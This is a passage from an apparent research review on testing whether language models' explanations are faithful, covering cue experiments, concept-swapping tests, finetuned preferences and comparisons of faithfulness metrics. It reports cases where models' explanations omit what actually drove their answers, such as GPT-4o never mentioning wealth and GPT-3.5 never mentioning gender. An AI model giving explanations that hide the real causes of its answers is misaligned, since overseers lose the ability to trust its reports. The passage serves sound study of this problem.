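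A consistency test can detect a hidden cause only if the related questions vary that cause. An ordinary set of related questions would probably miss the cause here. If the questions were about other chemicals and none mentioned a professor, the model might answer all of them as its explanation implied. The test would also miss a cue present in every question, such as a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) that tells the model to favour one company's products.

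### When models stop following the cue

Researchers can measure acknowledgement only in cases where the cue changed the answer. If a newer model ignores most cues, or if its developer has trained it to ignore them, few such cases remain. Young's experiment had an average of about 143 cases for each combination of model and hint. A model that followed a hint on only 1% of the 498 questions would provide five. If it acknowledged the hint in three of them, the 95% confidence interval for its true acknowledgement rate would run from about 15% to 95%.

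The few remaining cases are also likely to be unusual, such as questions the model was already unsure about. A rate from those cases isn't comparable with one from an older model that followed cues on almost every question.

A model with a lower acknowledgement rate can mislead less often. Suppose one model follows the cue on 40 of 100 questions and acknowledges it in 30 of those answers (75%), while another follows it on four questions and acknowledges it in one (25%). The first model's explanations omit the cue's influence ten times, and the second's omit it three times. Researchers should therefore report how often a model followed the cue as well as how often it acknowledged doing so.

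Tests based on prediction avoid the shortage of cases because they can use every question, whether or not a cue affected the answer. Mayne and colleagues list "persistent signal as model capabilities scale" among the advantages of NSG. But unlike experiments with cues, these tests don't show what caused the answer.

### Changing the concepts in a question

Researchers can also look for causes that were in the question from the start. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, asked GPT-3.5 whether a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman was better qualified to be a nurse. In 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and left everything else unchanged, the model chose the woman, now the 54-year-old, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills but never gender.

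Their method generalizes this test. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, such as the candidates' ages, and writes new versions that change or remove one concept at a time. The explained model answers each version 50 times. The causal effect $E$ of a concept is the average change in the model's answers:

$$E = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D_{\text{KL}}\big(P_k\,\|\,P_0\big)$$

Here $P_0$ contains the probability of each answer to the original question, $P_k$ contains the probabilities when the concept is changed to its $k$-th alternative value, and $K$ is the number of alternatives. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\text{KL}}$, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and is zero if they are identical.

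The researchers also calculate how often the explanations imply that each concept mattered. The faithfulness score for a question is the correlation, across its concepts, between these rates and the causal effects.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale. The low-income man asks for help with measurements, and the rich man double-checks the oven temperature. The model must say who is generally incompetent or choose "undetermined". Each cell in the table gives the concept's causal effect, followed by how often the explanations cited it.

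| Concept | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each man was doing | 0.37; 100% | 0.03; 100% | 0.03; 55% |
| What they had signed up for | 0.04; 2% | 0.03; 0% | 0.03; 0% |
| Their wealth | 0.28; 2% | 0.64; 0% | 0.03; 10% |
| Faithfulness | 0.72 | −0.34 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o's explanations always mentioned what the men were doing, which hardly affected its answers, and never mentioned their wealth, which affected the answers most. The model almost always chose "undetermined" for the original question, but when the researchers removed the information about wealth, it often chose the man who asked for help. Matton and colleagues conclude that the cause, which nobody had planted, was probably safety training that taught the model to avoid judgements about social groups. Its explanations mentioned only the ambiguity of the question.

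Claude's result shows how this measure differs from consistency. Claude kept choosing "undetermined" when the researchers removed or swapped the men's wealth, so a reader who expected no change would have predicted its answers correctly. But more than half of its explanations cited the men's actions, which had almost no effect on its answers. The faithfulness score of 0.45 is hard to interpret because all three concepts had the same tiny effect. The statistical model estimates the score using information from other questions, and the score's 90% interval runs from −0.18 to 1.00.

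The researchers scored 30 questions about social bias and 30 from medical exams. The brackets contain 90% intervals.

| Explained model | Social bias | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The oldest model has the highest score on both tasks, but the intervals overlap so much that the ranking is uncertain. Individual cases are more informative. In one medical question, a 19-year-old had collapsed at cheerleading practice and was refusing food. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer (0.32), but the explanations never mentioned it and always mentioned her vital signs, which had an effect of only 0.07.

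Changing one concept at a time can miss a real cause. If two symptoms each point to the same diagnosis, removing either one may leave the answer unchanged even though the model used both. An explanation that cited both would look unfaithful. Matton and colleagues acknowledge that their method sometimes fails when concepts are related, and suggest changing several together.

Their measure also doesn't capture the direction of an effect. For example, "I considered the candidates' genders" would count as a mention of gender, but a reader couldn't tell from it which candidate the model would prefer. So an explanation can do well on this test but be of little help in predicting the model's next answer.

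### Installing known preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make choices according to preferences that the researchers had generated at random. The models made decisions on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth, for example, was always choosing between two condos, which differed in five attributes such as size and ceiling height. Each attribute $i$ had a weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100, and the character chose the option $o$ with the higher total:

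$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\omega_i\, o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, rescaled so that attributes are comparable. For instance, if ceiling height had a weight of 80 and size a weight of −40, Macbeth would tend to choose small condos with high ceilings. The models were trained on 50 choices for each character and were never given the weights.

The researchers then used 50 new choices for each character to estimate the weights that each model had actually learned. In separate sessions, they asked each model how heavily it was weighing each attribute. They also trained the models further on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The table shows correlations, where 1 is a perfect match.

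| Comparison | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Installed weights and learned weights | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reported and learned weights, before training on reports | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reported and learned weights, after training on reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports from the original model, without installed preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |

Common sense can't be the main source of the reports, because the weights were random and a character was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. The near-zero correlations for the original models support this. The models also couldn't have inferred the weights by rereading their choices, because the choices and reports came from separate sessions.

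A rough calculation relates these correlations to a consistency score. If the differences between options are normally distributed and independent across attributes, two sets of weights with correlation $r$ lead to the same choice with a probability of about

$$1 - \frac{\arccos r}{\pi}$$

A reader who applied the weights GPT-4o reported would predict about 68% of its choices before the training on reports and about 77% after it, compared with 50% by guessing. The reports are therefore informative but far from complete.

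The training also transferred to decisions for 100 new characters, for whom the researchers had installed no preferences. The correlation between reported weights and the weights estimated from the models' choices rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini. This is better evidence of a general improvement than a gain on the installed preferences alone would be. But common sense could account for some of the match, because a belief that most people like large condos could influence both the choice and the report. Asking a different model to guess the weights would show how much of the match comes from shared beliefs.

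Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models were introspecting. Finetuning on the choices may also have taught the models to give matching reports without introspection. The experiment doesn't establish how the models compute a choice either. The researchers installed a pattern of choices and estimated the learned weights from behaviour, so a model that compared each new condo with remembered examples could produce the same weights. The check is therefore closer to a broad consistency test than to tracing the model's computation.

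### Testing the metrics

Zaman and Srivastava also used their edited models, in which the cause of the answer is known, to test the metrics. Several of the metrics damage a chain of thought and measure how the model's answer changes. The table shows how often these metrics, and CC-SHAP, gave the faithful chain of thought the better score on the fact-checking task.

| Metric | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
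|---|---|---|
| Cut the reasoning short | 75.2% | 41.6% |
| Replace the reasoning with dots | 82.4% | 28.0% |
| Insert mistakes | 49.3% | 40.5% |
| Paraphrase the reasoning | 56.1% | 56.3% |
| CC-SHAP | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Replacing the reasoning with dots gave the best result for Qwen and the worst for Gemma, where it favoured the unfaithful explanation in most pairs. A metric validated on one model can therefore fail badly on another. Paraphrasing was the steadiest metric across all four tasks. It beat chance in five of eight combinations of task and model, but its advantage was small. Three metrics and simulatability were also tested on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters, and results did not consistently improve with model size.

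The success rate also depends on how finely a metric scores explanations. When Zaman and Srivastava recorded only whether replacing the reasoning with dots changed Qwen's answer, the success rate was 0.8%, because the answer usually stayed the same for both explanations in a pair and ties count as failures. The rate rose to 82.4% when they used the change in the answer's probability. The consistency score could also produce many ties, since with six predictable questions it can take only seven values. Using the probability that the model assigns to each predicted answer would allow finer distinctions.

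The researchers mostly wrote the explanations themselves, because the edited models often didn't mention the new facts in their own explanations. A metric that works on clear, artificial explanations might do worse on the vaguer ones that models write.

When the cause of an answer is unknown, researchers can only compare faithfulness metrics with each other. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* labelled the same self-explanations with two such metrics, and the labels conflicted about half the time. One metric averages three checks, including whether the model detects that important words are missing from the question. The other is the test in which the model answers again given an edited explanation.

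That disagreement rate depends partly on the choice of cut-off. The first metric gives a continuous score, and the researchers labelled only the top quarter of explanations as faithful. If the second metric labelled three quarters of them as faithful, the labels would conflict for half of the explanations even if both metrics ranked every explanation in the same order. The study can't show which metric is more accurate, because nobody knew what had caused the answers.

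None of these studies measured the correlation between consistency scores over related questions and a causal test of the same explanations, and such a figure may not exist yet. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) comes closest, though it tested a different kind of score. It compared three concept-alignment metrics with an intervention-based measure, using five models and three sets of questions, and found average rank correlations from 0.00 to 0.22. A measure can therefore seem like a reasonable proxy for faithfulness and still have little or no correlation with a causal test, although consistency scores may do better than these metrics did.

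Zaman and Srivastava's edited models could provide the missing figure. Researchers would ask an edited model related questions and check whether the faithful explanation got the higher consistency score. The score should identify the faithful explanation for simple facts such as the capital of France. A harder test would use models that give the same answers by different methods, as in the addition example, where related questions may not distinguish the two explanations.
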